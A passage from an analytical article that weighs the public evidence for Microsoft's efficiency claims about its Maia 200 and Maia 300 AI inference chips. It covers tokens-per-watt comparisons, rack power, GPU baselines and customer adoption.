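SemiAnalysis lists Microsoft's cloud, Azure, among the large buyers of computing power that have reproduced, validated or supported the InferenceX benchmark, and links to Azure tests on Nvidia's GB200. Microsoft could presumably run the same tests on Maia 200.

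### Who can use the chip?

An outside laboratory would probably need Microsoft's help to test Maia 200. At launch, Microsoft reserved the chip for internal workloads and its own services and offered developers only a preview of the software tools, according to TechInformed. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator* reported in January that wider customer availability was "coming soon".

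By October, Microsoft had installed Maia 200 in the United States, Europe and Australia. The chip was running "limited Microsoft Copilot workloads", along with OpenAI models, Microsoft's own MAI models and open-source models, according to *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026). Guthrie said that GitHub Copilot and Foundry would follow by the end of the year, according to *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (Times of Oman, 2026), although TechRadar's launch coverage had described Microsoft as already using Maia 200 for workloads in Foundry.

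Developers could do some testing through Foundry, where they can send a model their own prompts and time the answers. Those times would measure the speed of Microsoft's service. To measure the speed of Maia 200 itself, developers would also need to know which chip produced each answer and how many other users were sharing it. They couldn't work out the chip's efficiency, because they couldn't measure its power use.

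### Signal65's paper

The most detailed outside account from the launch period is a February 2026 paper by Shrout, president of the research firm Signal65. Its title page includes the label "Signal65 Editorial" and the words "sponsored by". Shrout relied on specifications and Microsoft's statements rather than tests of the chip.

Shrout's paper isn't independent confirmation of any of the three claims, and its wording often reflects that. Shrout writes that Maia 200 "is presented as" a platform combining the chip, network and software, and that Microsoft "positions" it as one part of a mixed fleet.

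### Microsoft's own measurements

The only detailed test results for Maia 200 come from Microsoft itself, in its August paper and its Hot Chips talk. Neither includes a test of the FP4 comparison with Trainium3 or of the 30% claim.

For whole services, Microsoft has published ratios without the measurements behind them. Since July, most of these have concerned power:

| Date (2026) | Claim | Compared with | Workload |
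|---|---|---|---|
| July | Maia 200 gives 40% better performance per watt | not stated | MAI models |
| October | Maia 200 gives up to 1.7 times as many tokens per watt | leading GPUs | AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork |
| October | Maia 300 gives more than 2.5 times the performance per watt | Maia 200 | unclear |
| October | Maia 300 gives 40% more tokens per megawatt | "leading GPU-based systems" | unclear |

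The July claim is the hardest to interpret. Microsoft may have compared MAI models on Maia 200 with the same models on GPUs, in which case the 40% reflects the chip. It may instead have compared them with other models on Maia 200, or with their own earlier versions. In that case, much of the gain could come from the models, because a model that uses fewer weights for each token needs less energy on any chip.

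The October claim for Maia 200 is better defined because it specifies a unit of output, a group of products and a type of rival hardware. Chiappetta gives the figure as 1.7, but Nadella, as quoted by Times of Oman, said "up to" 1.7, which makes it a best case. The average gain across those products must be lower unless every feature gained the same amount.

The specifications make a gain of roughly this size plausible. At 750 watts, against heise's figure of about 1,200 for a GB200 GPU, Maia 200 has about 1.6 times the GPU's peak FP4 throughput per watt and 1.4 times its memory bandwidth per watt. With heise's figure of 880 watts for Maia 200, the ratios fall to 1.4 and 1.2. To achieve a gain of 1.7 times, Maia 200 would have to reach a somewhat larger share of its peak throughput or bandwidth than the GPU does, which is possible on software that Microsoft has tuned for its own products.

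### What is wrong with tokens per watt?

InfoQ reported that practitioners questioned the tokens-per-watt claim that led Microsoft's October announcement. Such a figure warrants caution without details of the test.

Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) points out that an AI cluster's output may vary widely depending on how its operator configures and uses it. In the SemiAnalysis example above, a GPU's output varies almost thirtyfold with the speed each user gets. The GPU may draw less power at the lower output, but not thirty times less. If two chips were equally efficient, a company could still easily produce a 1.7-fold advantage by running its own with larger batches than the rival's.

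A per-watt figure also depends on where engineers measure the power. InferenceX counts all the power a data centre must reserve from the electricity grid, including what it needs for cooling and power delivery, according to SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt*. A chip's TDP leaves most of that out. Press reports sometimes state the Maia 300 claim per watt and sometimes per megawatt, which doesn't change the 40%. The figure would depend on whether Microsoft counted the power of the chips alone, the racks or the whole building, and Microsoft does not appear to have said which.

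A Maia 200 rack seems to draw much more power per chip than the chip's 750-watt TDP. Microsoft says a Maia 300 rack, which draws up to 167 kilowatts, produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack, with more than 2.5 times the performance per watt. If both ratios come from the same test, a Maia 200 rack draws about 60 kilowatts. It holds 48 chips, half as many as the Maia 300 rack, so it draws about 1.24 kilowatts per chip, 65% more than the TDP.

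### Maia 300

Microsoft won't start using Maia 300 in production until 2027, so the chip's performance figures are forecasts. Like its predecessor, Maia 300 is an inference chip, and most of its improvements are in memory and networking.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity per chip (GB) | 216 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 7 | 18 |
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 |
| Largest cluster (chips) | 6,144 | 12,288 |

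The claim of seven times the tokens compares a Maia 300 rack with a Maia 200 rack. Peddie (2026) points out in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* that the new rack has twice as many chips, so the gain per chip is about 3.5 times. Headlines calling Maia 300 seven times as fast as Maia 200 would overstate the gain per chip by a factor of two.

Most of the remaining gain comes from memory. With twice as many chips and about 2.5 times the bandwidth per chip, the new rack can read data five times as fast. Peddie reports that compute rises by only up to 36%. Bandwidth alone could therefore make the rack about five times as fast at generating answers, but the gain in reading long prompts would be much smaller. Microsoft's January comparison with Trainium3 instead used peak arithmetic as the measure.

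Three changes could help explain the remaining factor of 1.4 between five times and seven, but Microsoft does not appear to have published a breakdown. Each new chip has more memory, which leaves room for more conversations at once. Switches now link all 96 chips in a rack, whereas Maia 200 has direct links only within trays of four. The new chip can also store data in less than three bits per number, which reduces the amount it has to read.

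### Which GPUs is Maia 300 up against?

Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, writes that "leading GPU-based systems" probably refers to Nvidia's products. Microsoft's other claims help narrow down which ones. If Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs, and Maia 300 produces 2.5 times as many as Maia 200, then Maia 300 should be about 4.25 times as efficient as those GPUs, but Microsoft claims an advantage of only 1.4 times.

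The simplest explanation is that Microsoft changed the baseline. The GPUs in the Maia 300 comparison would have to be about three times as efficient as those in the Maia 200 comparison. The obvious candidate is Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which Microsoft is also preparing to deploy. Nvidia reports that a Vera Rubin rack achieved up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack in MLPerf v6.1, without adjusting for any difference in power. The calculation isn't conclusive, because the 1.7 is a best case and the three ratios may come from different workloads. But if the baseline is Vera Rubin, Microsoft is comparing Maia 300 with much stronger GPUs than those it was using when it launched Maia 200.

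Maia 300 has the same memory capacity as Nvidia's Rubin GPU but about 20% less bandwidth, according to Deutscher. When memory bandwidth limits speed, Maia 300 can produce more tokens per megawatt only by using less power. Each Maia 300 accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts of its rack's power. If both chips used the same share of their bandwidth, Microsoft's claim of 40% more tokens per megawatt would require each Rubin GPU to account for about 3 kilowatts, or 220 kilowatts for a rack of 72. An operator with both systems could check these power figures without knowing anything about Microsoft's software.

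Microsoft's method is a little clearer than it was in January. In its October claims, Microsoft counted tokens and usually identified the kind of system it compared its chip with. But it still does not appear to have named the GPU, AI model, number format or response time behind either comparison with GPUs, and an outsider would need all four to repeat the test.

### Do customers' choices count as evidence?

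If a large customer tests a chip and then chooses it, that is some evidence of the chip's value, even if the test results stay private. Anthropic is such a customer for both Trainium3 and TPU v7, and can compare their speed on its own models with the prices Amazon and Google charge. Its choices don't prove that either chip is the cheapest available, since a company short of computing power may take whatever it can get.

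OpenAI's models run on Maia 200, but this is weaker evidence because Microsoft chose the chip and runs the models there for its own services. Their use does show that Maia 200 can handle leading models in production, which Microsoft had not shown with Qwen 2.5 7B.

Anthropic could become a more informative customer. The press reported in May 2026 that Microsoft and Anthropic were in talks about Maia chips. But Peddie notes that Microsoft named no outside customers when it presented Maia 300 in October, so the talks had apparently not led to a deal that Microsoft was ready to announce.

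The strongest evidence of this kind is Microsoft's own spending. Nadella called the plan to expand Maia to several gigawatts from 2027 the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon". Microsoft knows what its chips and its GPUs cost and how they perform on its workloads, and it would lose a lot of money if Maia were a poor choice. But the plan is mostly for chips newer than Maia 200, and Microsoft hasn't disclosed what share of its AI work they will do. The plan could also make sense even if Maia has no advantage in speed or efficiency, because a company with its own chip can negotiate better prices from Nvidia and is less exposed to shortages.
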